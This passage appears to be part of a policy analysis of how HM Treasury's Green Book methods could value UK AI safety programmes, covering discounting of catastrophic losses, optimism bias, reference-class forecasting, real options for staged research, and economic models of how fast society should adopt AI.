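HM Treasury uses the term "transformational change" for projects meant to change the course of an economy or a region. Critics had long complained that the Green Book assessed such projects badly, and these complaints prompted the 2026 discount rate review. The Green Book now says that transformational projects are often worth more as a group than the total of their separate values.

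Freeman and Groom read this as a warning about departments working separately. If each appraises only its own share, they can all miss the gains from combining the shares. For instance, a test showing that an AI model can help design a virus is worth more if another programme ensures that DNA suppliers check their orders. Freeman and Groom want exactly one department to include such gains in its analysis, so that nobody leaves them out or counts them twice.

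They also tested how large a benefit must be for its size alone to make its present value unreliable. For a benefit ten years away, the standard method overstates the value by more than 10% once the benefit exceeds 19.4% of consumption at an elasticity of 0.5, or 5.6% at an elasticity of 2. The lower threshold is about £77 billion a year for 45 million adults, although their annex misprints it as £77 trillion. Few projects come near that, so they conclude that non-marginality rarely affects government decisions.

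Their test covers only gains. For losses at an elasticity of 1.25, the standard method is off by more than 10% once consumption falls by about 14%. Ordinary recessions cause much smaller falls, but many of the disasters that motivate AI safety spending would cause much larger ones.

Freeman and Groom nevertheless recommend against relying on standard discount rates for transformational projects. Such projects may alter growth, affect several generations and leave room to change course later, and one centrally set rate cannot reflect all of that. Freeman and Groom would use explicit welfare analysis instead, as they would for benefits more than 125 years away. They also list catastrophic AI disruption among the cases where it may be impossible to assign probabilities. But they advise the Treasury to accept claims of impossibility only rarely, since people often make them when a probability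 is merely hard to estimate.

An AI safety programme costs so little that the Treasury might not consider it transformational. It would make more sense to judge the programme by the size of the outcomes it affects. Non-marginal analysis could be worth the effort for a £1 billion programme, but not for a £200,000 research grant.

The analysis would begin with a small set of futures. Suppose that slow and rapid AI progress are equally likely, and that everyone's consumption doubles under rapid progress. The illustrative catastrophe kills a tenth of the population and halves the survivors' consumption for ten years. Its probability is 1% in the slow future and 5% in the rapid one, and the programme removes 0.5% of the risk in each. The analyst then chooses a wellbeing function. An elasticity of 1.25 and a value of £2.5 million per life give 6.5 − 4c^(−0.25), where c is consumption as a multiple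 of its forecast level. The table gives losses in years of forecast consumption, at £25,000 a year, before discounting and ordinary growth.

| | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| Loss per resident from deaths | 10.0 | 12.5 |
| Loss per resident from lower consumption | 6.8 | 5.7 |
| Total loss per resident | 16.8 | 18.3 |
| Cut in probability | 0.005 points | 0.025 points |
| Programme's benefit | £1,450m | £7,880m |

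The average benefit is about £4.7 billion. The catastrophe does slightly more harm in the richer future because people there have better lives to lose.

The same function also gives the cost of any delay to useful AI. Doubling everyone's consumption raises wellbeing by the equivalent of 0.64 of a year's consumption for each year it lasts, or £1.1 trillion a year across the population. If the programme delayed that doubling by one day, the expected cost would be £1.5 billion, more than its budget, and a delay of a little over three days would cancel its benefit. Marginal valuation would overstate the cost of each day by 57%, because it values every extra pound of consumption as much as the first. It also understates the harm of a collapse, so both errors make safety spending look less worthwhile.

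A minister would need to see these results together with the elasticity, the value of life and the lowest wellbeing the analyst allowed. The analyst would also need to give extinction its own row and show a separate figure for the cost of delay for each part of the programme.

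## Optimism bias in costs and in results

The illustrative programme's benefit-cost ratio of 1.12 depends on the programme costing what its sponsors expect and cutting the risk by as much as they hope. Estimates for public projects often understate cost and time and overstate benefits. This tendency is called optimism bias, and HM Treasury requires officials to correct for it explicitly at the start of an appraisal. The programme's ratio falls below one if costs rise by more than 12%, or if its effect falls short by more than 11%.

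### Bias, risk and contingency

An estimate can be wrong without being biased. Suppose a department expects ten laboratories to cost £100 million each. If five cost £80 million and five cost £120 million, every estimate was wrong but the total was right. If the ten cost £147 million on average, the estimates were biased and the department needed a bigger budget from the start.

A risk is something an official can name, such as a supplier going bankrupt. The adjustment for optimism bias covers overruns on similar projects from all causes, including unforeseen ones. The two overlap, so officials reduce the adjustment as they find and prevent particular risks. Contingency is the allowance in the financial plan for whatever remains. The project team does not usually receive this money, because the government insures itself, but the department uses the figure to set the size of its reserves.

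The Treasury once corrected for optimism bias partly through its 6% discount rate, which included an allowance for procurement risk. The *Review of Large Public Procurement in the UK* (2002), which the Treasury commissioned from the engineering consultancy Mott MacDonald, criticised this approach as too general because risks vary between projects. A high discount rate also favours projects that defer their costs. The Treasury's current adjustments for optimism bias come from the review.

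### How officials make the adjustment

Officials should start with their own organisation's past forecasting errors. If they have no such record, they can use the standard percentages in HM Treasury's *Optimism Bias*. They start with the upper figure for their type of project and reduce it in proportion to how well the team has dealt with common causes of overruns, such as an inadequate business case. They then add the resulting percentage to the capital cost and adjust the duration in a similar way. An independent reviewer should check the evidence for any reduction.

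| Project type | Added to capital cost, upper and lower | Added to duration, upper and lower |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment and development | 200%, 10% | 54%, 10% |
| Non-standard civil engineering | 66%, 6% | 25%, 3% |
| Non-standard buildings | 51%, 4% | 39%, 2% |
| Standard civil engineering | 44%, 3% | 20%, 1% |
| Outsourcing | 41%, 0% (operating cost) | None given |
| Standard buildings | 24%, 2% | 4%, 1% |

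The upper figure reflects the average past overrun, not the worst case. Those overruns were measured from the outline business case, so a project at an earlier stage may need a higher figure. The lower figure is the target for a well-managed project by the time the government signs the contract.

HM Treasury's *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026), issued in June, applies the 66% figure to an unusual civil engineering project with an estimated cost of £100 million. The team then spends £10 million to prevent a problem that would have added £30 million:

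> Remaining adjustment = £66m − £30m = £36m
>
> Cost including the adjustment = £100m + £10m + £36m = £146m

The Treasury deducts the full £30 million without saying how likely the problem was. If the chance was 50%, preventing it would save £15 million on average, and the total would be £161 million. The example also puts £110 million in the economic case and the remaining £36 million in the financial case. Read literally, that leaves the £36 million out of the benefit-cost ratio. The older guidance instead adds the remaining adjustment to the project's total cost. An official who wants a realistic ratio should include the £36 million.

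These percentages are still in force. The June examples refer officials to them, and HM Treasury describes its October revision of the Green Book as a change to discounting. The consultancy Oxford Global Projects has produced newer estimates, and *Peer review of optimism bias research report* judged its analysis rigorous. However, most of the data came from large and complex projects, so the reviewers doubted that the recommendations suited smaller ones, which would include a £200,000 research grant.

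### Evidence from past projects

Mott MacDonald reviewed 80 large public projects from the previous 20 years and found enough information to analyse 50, each worth more than £40 million in 2001 prices. Among the traditionally procured projects, capital costs were on average 47% higher than planned and the works took 17% longer.

Some project types had few examples. The recorded cost overrun for equipment and development was 214%, but a single project pushed that figure up sharply. The Treasury puts "leading edge projects" in this category, so the percentage that seems most relevant to AI is among the least reliable.

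The evidence on benefits is weaker still. The average shortfall in benefits was only 2%, but some business cases had never estimated the benefits, and most projects had no later appraisal to check them. The researchers sometimes relied on the opinion of the person they interviewed. Mott MacDonald could not recommend a standard adjustment for benefits, so HM Treasury's guidance has none. Officials without better evidence use break-even analysis. The Treasury refers them to its guide for local partnerships, *Supporting public service transformation* (2014), for an example of adjusting benefits.

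Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish scholar of large projects, has collected much more data. His 2006 paper, *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, reports average cost overruns of 45% for rail and 20% for roads. Rail schemes attracted 51% fewer passengers than forecast, though roads carried slightly more traffic than expected. Bad data or poor models do not explain these errors well, because errors from those sources should average about zero and shrink as forecasters learn. The average was far from zero, and cost forecasts had not become more accurate in 70 years.

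Flyvbjerg attributes the errors partly to self-deception and partly to sponsors who misrepresent their projects to win funding. Mott MacDonald reported that optimism bias had fallen in recent years and credited better management, but the National Audit Office, which examines British public spending, describes the problem as persistent.

*The Cost-Benefit Fallacy* (Flyvbjerg and Bester, 2021) concludes from data on 2,062 public investments that benefit-cost ratios are typically overstated by 50% to 200%, depending on the type of project. With an error of that size, the illustrative programme's true ratio would be between 0.37 and 0.75. The estimates are based on construction costs and demand soon after opening, so they are better evidence of forecasting errors than of whether the projects were worth building.

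Flyvbjerg's remedy is reference-class forecasting, which the British government adopted for large transport projects in 2004. The forecaster finds a group of similar past projects, works out how their results were distributed, and places the new project in that distribution. This avoids having to predict each thing that might go wrong.

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, whose research inspired the method, learned its value while on a team writing a school curriculum in Israel. His colleagues expected to finish in 18 to 30 months. A curriculum expert among them then recalled that about 40% of similar teams had given up and that none of the others had finished in less than seven years. The team carried on anyway and took eight years. Schools rarely used the curriculum, which even an accurate forecast of cost and time would not have predicted.

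### What AI safety work might cost

Some AI safety spending fits the Treasury's categories. Britain's planned £100 million laboratory for detecting biological threats might count as a non-standard building, which would raise the estimate to £151 million, or as leading-edge equipment, which would raise it to £300 million. The announced sum may already include an adjustment for optimism bias.

Most of the money for testing and alignment research goes on salaries, grants and computing time. These are mainly operating costs, and the Treasury has a standard percentage adjustment for those only in outsourcing. Good management may also reduce overruns less than it does in construction, because managers can check a contractor's record before hiring it but can't find out in advance whether a new idea will work. Innovation and technology account for 35% of the cost overrun in the equipment and development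 category, so if managers removed every other cause, the 200% adjustment would fall only to 70%.

A research programme with a fixed budget may never overspend, but if the work costs 50% more than expected, the £1 billion pays for only two-thirds of it. The programme's benefit-cost ratio falls to 0.75 whether the government pays the extra or accepts two-thirds of the effect. An official who both raised the cost and cut the effect for this reason would count the same error twice.

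Delay can do more harm than extra cost because safety work, unlike a railway that opens late, loses its purpose if it is completed after the catastrophe. Adding the standard 54% for leading-edge projects to the planned duration, a ten-year programme would take just over 15 years, which is still in time for a catastrophe in year 20. A five-year programme meant to prevent a catastrophe in year 5 would finish towards the end of year 8.

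### Whether the work succeeds

The programme's sponsors may also have overestimated how much it reduces the risk. At the 3% discount rate, the possible corrections are:

> Costs up by half: £955m ÷ £1,280m = 0.75
>
> Effect halved: £478m ÷ £853m = 0.56
>
> Both: £478m ÷ £1,280m = 0.37

A 50% cost increase is close to the average in Mott MacDonald's sample. No similar data support halving the effect, because estimates of risk reduction per pound are themselves assumptions. An official could look for a reference class, but the result would depend largely on which class they chose. The next table reduces the programme's effect in line with each class's record and leaves its cost unchanged. The drug figure is a rough industry average.

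| Reference class | Record | Programme's ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Large UK projects (Mott MacDonald) | Benefits 2% below forecast | 1.10 |
| Curriculum teams (Flyvbjerg) | 40% gave up | 0.67 |
| Rail schemes (Flyvbjerg) | Passengers 51% below forecast | 0.54 |
| Drugs entering human trials | About 90% never approved | 0.11 |

None of these cases closely matches AI safety research. Engineers know how to build a bridge that stands up, so the record of large public works is weak evidence about research that may not work at all. The curriculum teams are a closer match because they were small groups of specialists attempting something new, but the 40% figure is one expert's recollection.

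Drug development has the most in common with alignment research. Many drugs that look promising in the laboratory fail in people, and a method that controls today's AI models may fail on more capable ones. Trials show whether a drug works, but a safety method may not get its real test until a dangerous system exists, so researchers could count it as a success for years before it failed.

A programme can also fund several methods and may need only one to work. If ten independent projects each had a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 65%, and the programme's ratio would be 0.73 instead of 0.11. If all ten relied on the same mistaken assumption about how AI systems behave, they would fail together, so funding ten would be little better than funding one.

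Before applying any success rate, an official has to check whether the sponsor's estimate already includes the chance of failure. Suppose the chance of the catastrophe is 1%, and the research has a one-in-ten chance of removing a tenth of it. On average, the research cuts the risk by 0.01 percentage points, the figure in the illustrative programme. Multiplying that average by one in ten would count the chance of failure twice. Applying the success rate is justified only if 0.01 points is what the programme would achieve if it worked.

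Flyvbjerg concedes that choosing a reference class is harder for new technologies, and that past projects may not predict unprecedented outcomes. However, he argues that most projects are new only to the people planning them. That is true of a government's first large computing centre, but much less true of its first attempt to control a system more capable than its designers.

### Errors in the other direction

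Appraisals can also understate the value of safety work, because the benefit-cost ratio leaves out benefits that officials cannot price. If an official treated the avoided catastrophe as a matter of national security and gave it no money value, the illustrative programme would have no priced benefits and its ratio would fall to zero, a bigger change than any correction for optimism would make.

An analysis that puts a monetary value on avoiding a catastrophe may still leave other benefits unvalued. For example, a testing institute gives ministers staff who understand the technology and can advise them in an emergency. If the programme's costs were 50% higher and its effect 50% smaller, such benefits would need a present value of £802 million, or about £12 per resident, for it to break even. That seems a lot for advice alone, though perhaps not if the same staff also helped to prevent smaller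 disasters.

Unpriced effects can be harmful too. A test that misses a danger may reassure a developer who would otherwise have been more careful. An official who uses unpriced benefits to justify spending with a weak benefit-cost ratio should look just as hard for unpriced costs.

The baseline, which is the forecast of what would happen without the programme, can also be wrong. Suppose officials expect AI companies to find 80 of every 100 dangerous flaws unaided, and a public institute to find a quarter of the rest, which is five. If the companies found only 60, the institute would find ten of the remaining 40. That doubling would bring a programme whose benefit-cost ratio had fallen to 0.56, because its sponsors overestimated its effect, back up to 1.12.

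Such baselines may be too optimistic. Companies' plans for safety testing are also forecasts by people who want to finish a project, and competition gives them a motive to cut the work short. The Treasury defines optimism bias as an error about government interventions, so an official could correct the estimate for the institute but accept the companies' promises without adjustment. A baseline could also be too pessimistic. If the companies found 90 of the 100 flaws, the institute would add only two or three, and a benefit-cost ratio of 1.12 would fall to 0.56. Officials could check for either error by comparing what companies have promised with what they have done.

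### When a rare success carries most of the value

Cutting every estimate by the same percentage works reasonably well for roads, whose results are fairly similar. It can produce badly wrong estimates for research, where most projects may achieve almost nothing and the benefits of one may cover the costs of all the others.

Suppose each project costs £10 million and has a 1 in 100 chance of producing something worth £2 billion. The true benefit-cost ratio is 2. An official who checks 50 past projects, the number in Mott MacDonald's analysis, has a 61% chance of finding no successes and concluding that such research is worthless. If the sample includes one success, the ratio appears to be 4.

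A standard reduction also treats different kinds of uncertainty alike. Halving a project's estimated value is probably too harsh if the project has a 90% chance of a small, well-understood benefit. If a project has an estimated 1% chance of an enormous benefit, the true chance might be 0.1%, in which case halving the value is far too small a correction, or 5%, in which case the value should be raised.

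Sponsors of weak public works can misuse this argument. A railway has room for only so many extra passengers, while every developer can copy a safety method, although the method can't remove more risk than there is. If the chance of the illustrative catastrophe is 1%, eliminating that risk would give the programme a benefit-cost ratio of 112. A 1 in 112 chance of complete success would then be enough to break even, but nobody has evidence that the programme's chance is that high.

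One of HM Treasury's June examples shows how officials can reject research even after estimating its average value. To reduce pollution, they compare new technology, with a net value of £60 million give or take £20 million, with a larger clean-up team, at £55 million give or take £5 million. They choose the team because the technology is riskier. They have a fair reason, since the technology might miss the pollution target, but the £60 million is already an expected value, so it should include the chance of disappointing results. For a government that funds many small projects with unrelated risks, a wide range alone is a weak reason to give up £5 million of expected benefit.

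For AI safety research, officials would do better to estimate the cost, the chance that the work succeeds and the effect if it does, and to correct each using its own evidence. If they raise the programme's cost by half and cut its chance of success from 10% to 5%, but leave the effect of success unchanged, the ratio is again 0.37. A minister can now see, however, that the lower chance of success reduced the ratio more than the higher cost did. A small trial of the method might improve the estimate of that chance before the government committed the full £1 billion.

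## Real options: learning, waiting and stopping

The illustrative programme's ratio of 1.12 is based on ministers approving the £1 billion once and spending it over ten years, even if the work has plainly failed by year 3. In practice, governments can expand, delay, change or stop a project as information arrives. Economists call the right to do any of these, without the obligation, a real option. An appraisal that ignores such options undervalues a project that the government can stop early and overvalues one that it cannot undo.

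### Deciding once and deciding later

Two 1974 papers, one by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher and the other by the economist Claude Henry, set out the basic result that replacing an uncertain benefit with its average makes an irreversible choice look too attractive. Arrow and Fisher considered land that a government could develop or preserve, and Henry considered irreversible investments more generally. For example, a government that leaves a valley alone can still flood it later, but it can't undo the flooding.

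> Value of deciding now = the larger of zero and the average outcome
>
> Value of deciding later = the average of the larger of zero and each outcome

Suppose damming a valley is equally likely to gain £100 million or lose £60 million. The average is a gain of £20 million, so the dam passes a cost-benefit test if the government must decide now or never. If the government could learn the outcome before deciding, it would build only in the good case, for an average gain of £50 million. Arrow and Fisher called the extra £30 million quasi-option value. It exists even if the government doesn't mind risk, but it disappears if no information is coming or nobody would act on it. Any cost of delay must be subtracted from it.

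Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck extended the idea to business in their 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty*. In their best-known example, a factory costs $1,600 and makes one item a year, forever. The item sells for $200 now, and from next year it will sell for either $300 or $100, with equal probability. The interest rate is 10%.

> Build now = −$1,600 + $2,200 = $600
>
> Wait a year and build only if the price rises = 0.5 × (−$1,600 + $3,300) ÷ 1.1 = $773

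Building now is profitable, but waiting is worth $173 more. When prices move continually, the same logic gives a minimum ratio of value to cost:

> Build when value ÷ cost is above β ÷ (β − 1)
>
> β = ½ − (r − y) ÷ σ² + √[((r − y) ÷ σ² − ½)² + 2r ÷ σ²]

Here *r* is the interest rate, *σ* measures how much the project's value fluctuates in a year, and *y* is the yearly income the owner gives up by waiting, as a share of that value. With *r* and *y* at 4% and *σ* at 20%, *β* is 2, and the project should be worth twice its cost before anyone builds it. If *y* is 10% instead, the required ratio of value to cost falls to about 1.3.

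The factory's owner can wait before spending and learn next year's price without doing anything, but a government mostly finds out whether a safety method works by paying people to try it. The first years of a research programme therefore create a new option, to continue with a method that has shown promise. So the rule does not imply that a safety programme with a ratio of 1.12 should wait.

### The programme in stages

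Suppose the programme has a 20% chance of working, in which case it cuts the risk of catastrophe by 0.05 percentage points. Otherwise it achieves nothing. The average cut is still 0.01 points. After year 3, a review finds out which case is true and ministers stop the programme if it has failed. At a discount rate of 3%:

> Years 1 to 3, spent in either case = £283m
>
> Years 4 to 10, spent only if the approach works = 0.2 × £570m = £114m
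>
> Expected cost = £397m, instead of £853m
>
> Expected benefit = 0.2 × 0.0005 × 6.9 million × £2.5m ÷ 1.03²⁰ = £955m
>
> Benefit-cost ratio = £955m ÷ £397m = 2.4

The benefit is unchanged because stopping a failed approach loses nothing. The option to stop is worth £456 million and raises the benefit-cost ratio far more than cutting the discount rate from 3.5% to 3% did. It also makes approaches that are unlikely to work easier to justify, because a review lowers the chance of success needed for the programme to break even from 18% to about 7%.

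Suppose the government can also expand the programme if the approach works, doubling the spending in years 4 to 10 and raising the cut in risk from 0.05 to 0.08 points. The extra money reduces risk by less than the original money does, but the benefit-cost ratio still rises to 3.0 because the government spends the extra only if the approach works.

These ratios assume a perfect review, which is unlikely. Researchers can check whether a method finds faults planted in a model, or whether it still works on next year's model, but both tests are indirect. The table shows how different mistakes in the review change the ratios.

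| Review after year 3 | Expected cost | Expected benefit | Ratio | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | £397m | £955m | 2.41 | £558m |
| Misses half the failures | £625m | £955m | 1.53 | £330m |
| Right three times in four, for successes and failures alike | £482m | £716m | 1.48 | £234m |
| Wrongly stops half the successes | £340m | £478m | 1.41 | £138m |
| No better than a coin toss | £568m | £478m | 0.84 | −£90m |
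| Ministers never stop the programme | £853m | £955m | 1.12 | £102m |

Stopping an approach that would have worked loses much more than finishing one that fails. In present value, an approach that works is worth £4,776 million and finishing the work costs £570 million, so ministers should continue unless the chance of success has fallen below about 12%. A review that is right less than about 65% of the time cannot lower the chance that far, so ministers would do better to ignore it.

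The last row may be the most realistic. By year 3 the programme has staff, a building, a minister who announced it and perhaps a town that depends on it. Its managers will probably know more about its failings than the reviewers do, and will have good reason to ask for another two years. Each ten-point rise in the chance that ministers would stop a failing programme is worth about £46 million. An official who claims the ratio of 2.4 should therefore say who will conduct the review, what result would end the funding, and whether funding ends automatically unless someone renews it.

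Flexibility also has drawbacks. Good researchers may want more than a three-year contract, and suppliers charge for the right to cancel. HM Treasury tells officials to include potential cancellation costs in the expected cost of risk. A £50 million charge for stopping after year 3 would lower the ratio from 2.4 to 2.2.

An earlier review saves more money. The ratio would be 3.8 with a perfect review after year 1 and 1.8 with one after year 5. But one year may be too short to distinguish a bad idea from a good one that starts slowly, so the best date depends on how quickly the evidence improves.

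### Starting now or waiting

The government could also do nothing for three years and then decide. If it learned nothing in that time, it would face the same staged programme. Discounting would make the delay worth £34 million, but that gain would disappear if starting late reduced the benefit by more than 3.5%.

Waiting looks much better if other countries find out whether the approach works. Suppose their research will show this by year 3, at no cost to Britain. Britain would then start only if the approach worked, for an expected cost of £156 million. Waiting would be better than starting now unless the delay lost more than a quarter of the benefit. If there were a 10% chance each year that AI would move beyond the point where the work can help, a three-year delay would lose 27% of the expected benefit, just enough to make starting now the better choice.

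A government that waits for others to fund the research is free-riding, and if every government waits, the research never gets done. For alignment research and testing methods, the information comes mainly from doing the work, which favours a small early start. Waiting makes more sense for large purchases whose value depends on outside developments, such as a computing centre designed for chips that may soon be obsolete.

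### How fast should society adopt AI?

Economists have used the same reasoning to study how quickly society should adopt AI. Their models don't address the size of a safety budget, but they help to show the value of the information from safety work.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy where each sector can switch from an old technology to a faster-growing new one. The new technology may have disastrous uses, and if a disaster comes, some sectors that have switched cannot switch back. They suggest, for example, that schools might be unable to remove language models even after finding that they harm learning. The damage grows with the technology's power. The planner, a hypothetical government choosing for society, is indifferent to risk.

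> Switch a sector when: extra output now > yearly chance of disaster × chance of lock-in × loss if locked in

Society learns whether the technology is disastrous only by waiting, and each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one will ever happen. In the paper's example, there is a 20% chance that the technology is disastrous, a disaster would take 20 years on average to appear, and half the sectors using the technology would be unable to abandon it. The 20% chance falls to 13% after ten years without a disaster and to 3% after 40.

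Adoption should then start slowly and speed up later. If the new technology adds 0.6 percentage points to yearly growth, the first sectors should switch after about 18 years, and full adoption takes about 40. If it adds 1.8 points, the first sectors should switch after about nine years, but full adoption takes almost 60. Faster growth makes a future disaster larger and makes a short delay less important compared with everything that comes afterwards.

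Those decades come mostly from the assumed speed of learning. If a disaster took an average of two years to appear instead of 20, full adoption in the slower case would take about 12 years instead of 43. The example also assumes that no sector uses the technology at the start, which is no longer true of AI. For a safety budget, the useful result is that halving the chance of lock-in, where adoption can't be reversed, brings full adoption forward by about ten years. Spending that keeps older systems working, or makes an AI system easier to remove, could therefore bring growth sooner as well as improve safety.

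Private firms would adopt the technology too fast, because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman propose a tax on its use equal to the expected harm that firms ignore. In their example, the tax on the most dangerous sector would start at about 99% of what the sector produces with AI, which is close to a ban. If regulators can't set a separate tax for each sector, they could keep the technology out of the sectors where it could do the most harm until it has a better record.

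Everything so far assumes that society can learn about AI's harms without using AI. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, uses a two-period model to study what happens if it can't. Wider use in the first period makes people more likely to discover hidden harm before the second. Gans compares this "learning by doing" with "lab learning", where tests can find the harm before anyone adopts the technology.

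The next table uses an invented case in which harm, if it exists, is four times the benefit, the second period counts 90% as much as the first, and a laboratory would find half of any harm. Each entry is the probability of harm above which the government should limit first-period use. The thresholds are calculated from the model's payoffs because some formulas in Gans's draft do not match those payoffs.

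| How society learns | If it can reverse adoption | If it cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | Full use up to 25% | Full use up to 25% |
| By using AI | Full use up to 39% | Full use up to 15%, partial use up to 29% |
| In a laboratory | Full use up to 25% | Full use up to 19%, then wait |

Learning by doing favours faster adoption when mistakes are reversible, because a government can learn from a bad first period and then change course. When mistakes are permanent, a government that was inclined to adopt becomes more cautious, while one that was slightly too worried to adopt allows a limited trial.

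The model can also be used to value testing. Suppose harm is 30% likely and adoption is irreversible. Without tests, the government should not adopt AI, so it gets no benefit. If a laboratory can find half of all harms, adopting AI in the second period is justified when the tests find none, and having that option is worth 22% of one period's full benefit. If the laboratory can find 80% of harms, the figure rises to 47%. The gain comes from using AI with more confidence, so an appraisal that counted only avoided disasters would miss it, just as it would miss the growth in Jones's models.

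Gans was writing mainly about job losses, misinformation and cyber attacks. Learning by doing suits harms like these because many of them depend on how people respond, which a laboratory can't reproduce. A social media algorithm may look harmless in a short test and still change behaviour once millions use it. Governments can also reverse some mistakes, for example by withdrawing a bad tutoring system after a year of poor exam results. The argument for going faster is much weaker when the first clear sign of harm could be a catastrophe such as extinction, because no one could then correct the mistake.

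In newer work, society learns in both ways at once, and the company developing the technology may know more than the regulator. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) finds that an adaptive speed limit gives the best guaranteed result, whatever the company knows and however far its interests differ from society's. This limit is a cap on the scale of the technology that rises over time at a pace that depends on what the regulator learns.

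The company can still go slower than the cap. In the model, it receives more of the gains than society does or suffers less of the harm, so if it chooses to hold back, society would want it to hold back too. The regulator therefore benefits from the company's private knowledge without having to obtain it. An earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), explains that the limit should be a hard one because, without a quota, the worst outcomes could be arbitrarily bad.

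Koh and Sanguanmoo also address the minister who won't stop a failed programme. Many policies look good when announced but give the regulator a reason to abandon them later. Of the policies with the best guarantee, the adaptive speed limit is the only one the regulator would always want to keep. The proof assumes that there is only one company and that it cannot exceed the cap. Rivals in other countries would make both assumptions less realistic.

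Their model can also include the possibility that safety research may make a dangerous technology safe. A slower pace then gives researchers time to fix the technology as well as to learn about it. A pause is therefore worth more when it is combined with a safety research programme.

### Irreversible losses on both sides

Arrow and Fisher's valley example has only one irreversible choice, but AI has several, and these are reasons to go slowly. A model cannot be recalled once its code is public, a company may become too important to close, and extinction is permanent.

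But delay also causes permanent losses. If an AI system would have found a cancer treatment in 2030 and a pause moves the discovery to 2032, the treatment comes too late for the people who die in between. A country that pauses also never gets back the output it gave up, which can be large if AI greatly speeds up growth. If it pauses alone, it may lose its lead to a less careful rival, and a temporary restriction may remain after the reasons for it are gone. The adoption models leave most of this out. In both Acemoglu and Lensman's model and Gans's, a society that waits can adopt the technology later on the same terms.

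The size and likelihood of the losses therefore matter more than their irreversibility. A two-year delay means losing two years of benefits and perhaps a lead, while extinction would mean losing everything that would have followed. That difference supports caution if the chance of extinction is high enough, but if the chance is one in a billion, the deaths of patients waiting for treatment are the larger loss.

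Stopping a safety programme is also partly irreversible. Specialists leave for companies, developers withdraw access to their models, and rebuilding the team may take years. If ministers stop a programme that was working, they may be unable to undo the mistake, which is another reason to favour continuing in a close case.

Winter and Bullock argue in *Radical Optionality* that anyone who thinks transformative AI is possible should support radical efforts to keep governments' options open. Their argument is persuasive for cheap measures such as hiring technical staff, which help under almost any later policy. It is less helpful for deciding how fast to develop AI, because keeping one option open can close another. A pause, for example, preserves the chance to stop AI development but may give up the chance to lead it.

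### What the guidance recommends

The UK Treasury suggests using decision trees for sequential choices, especially when a decision is irrevocable or expensive to reverse. It describes real options analysis as useful for projects that are very uncertain or hard to undo after the first investment. It also warns that the method usually needs probabilities and can produce "spurious accuracy". That warning applies to the staged programme, whose ratio of 2.4 depends on an invented 20% chance of success.

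Freeman and Groom write in their 2026 review of the discount rate that issues of irreversibility, "such as extinction or lock-in", are better handled by real options than by standard discounting. The sentence appears in a passage on the environment, so they probably meant the extinction of species, but their reasoning also applies to AI. A discount rate can reduce the weight given to a permanent loss, but it does not measure the value of still being able to prevent that loss after learning more. Real options analysis still requires estimates of how bad extinction would be and how likely it is.

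The most detailed official advice concerns climate change. The UK government's *Accounting for the effects of climate change* recommends either testing policies that last beyond 2040 under severe warming or using real options analysis. Its example compares two flood walls, assuming a 50% chance of severe climate change. An ordinary wall costs 100 and prevents damage of 170 if the change is severe. The alternative is to spend 60 on groundworks now and 50 on the wall later if it is needed.

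> Ordinary wall = −100 + (0.5 × 170) = −15
>
> Upgradable wall = −60 + 0.5 × (170 − 50) = 0

The guidance values the upgradable wall at +5, which would be right if the upgrade cost 40. On the stated costs, the project just breaks even with the option to upgrade, compared with a clear loss without it. The guidance adds that the option helps only if somebody monitors the climate closely enough to know when to upgrade.

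The Thames Estuary 2100 plan is the best-known British example of this approach. The project began in 2002 and spent six years studying the tidal river from west London to the sea, according to weADAPT's *Accounting for the Effects of Climate Change*. The Thames Barrier was designed to last until 2030 and to withstand a flood expected once in 1,000 years, according to Canada in Changing Climate's *Managing uncertainty in the appraisal of adaptation options for addressing sea-level rise*. Planners did not know how far the sea would rise, so they risked building a new barrier that was either unnecessarily large or too small to be useful.

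The Thames Estuary 2100 plan protects 1.42 million people and £321 billion of homes. Its planners drew up four packages of measures but postponed the largest decision, what to do about the Thames Barrier. The Environment Agency, which runs the plan, intends to decide by 2040 and have the chosen option in place by 2070. Until then it maintains and raises the existing defences. It checks indicators such as the condition of the flood walls and the number of homes every five years, and updates the plan every ten, according to the Environment Agency's *Taking an adaptive approach*. The ten-year review, whose findings came out in 2021, showed that sea-level rise had sped up and that climate change was wearing out the defences faster.

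Few other projects have followed it. The Climate Change Committee's *Outcomes Infrastructure Investment case study* (2019) found no solid examples of anyone using the earlier version of the climate guidance. Research for the Environment Agency's *Accounting for adaptive capacity in FCERM options appraisal*, a report on flood and coastal defence, found that planners still tended to build for a bad case from the start, partly because they lacked clear methods for valuing flexibility. Engineers rarely do the analysis even with a century of tide records, so a department appraising AI research is unlikely to do it unprompted.

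### How long the option to wait lasts

The Thames planners can wait to decide because the sea rises slowly and they can measure it. AI is advancing much faster. METR, an independent group that tests AI systems, tracks the length of tasks that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long they take skilled people. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (METR, 2026) reported in November that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months on METR's tasks, which are mostly software work. It was about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach up to 27 hours.

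> Growth in six months = 2^(6 ÷ 3.6) ≈ 3 times
>
> Growth in one year = 2^(12 ÷ 3.6) ≈ 10 times
>
> Growth in three years = 2^(36 ÷ 3.6) ≈ 1,000 times

Three more years at that pace would take models from 27 hours to about 14 years of full-time work. The trend may not last that long, and a model that can do long software tasks can't necessarily cause a catastrophe. Still, a government that waits three years for better information should expect to be deciding about a very different technology, and much of what it learned about today's models might be out of date.

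Fast progress also lowers the value of waiting. Waiting is worthwhile only if knowledge about the danger grows faster than the danger does, and METR finds that AI abilities are becoming harder to measure as they improve. One good argument for waiting is that more capable AI may make safety research cheaper, so a pound spent in 2028 could buy more of it than a pound spent now. That supports holding some money back, provided the work can still be finished in time.

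In Gan's 18-month scenario, slowing the development of stronger AI gives safety knowledge more time to build up, but it also prolongs exposure to each dangerous AI model, because some of the risk grows with each month of use. Gan's model limits the delay at any stage to 12 months, to represent a rival who might overtake. Safety work should also get a larger share of computing power early on, relative to serving customers, because knowledge gained early protects against all later risks.

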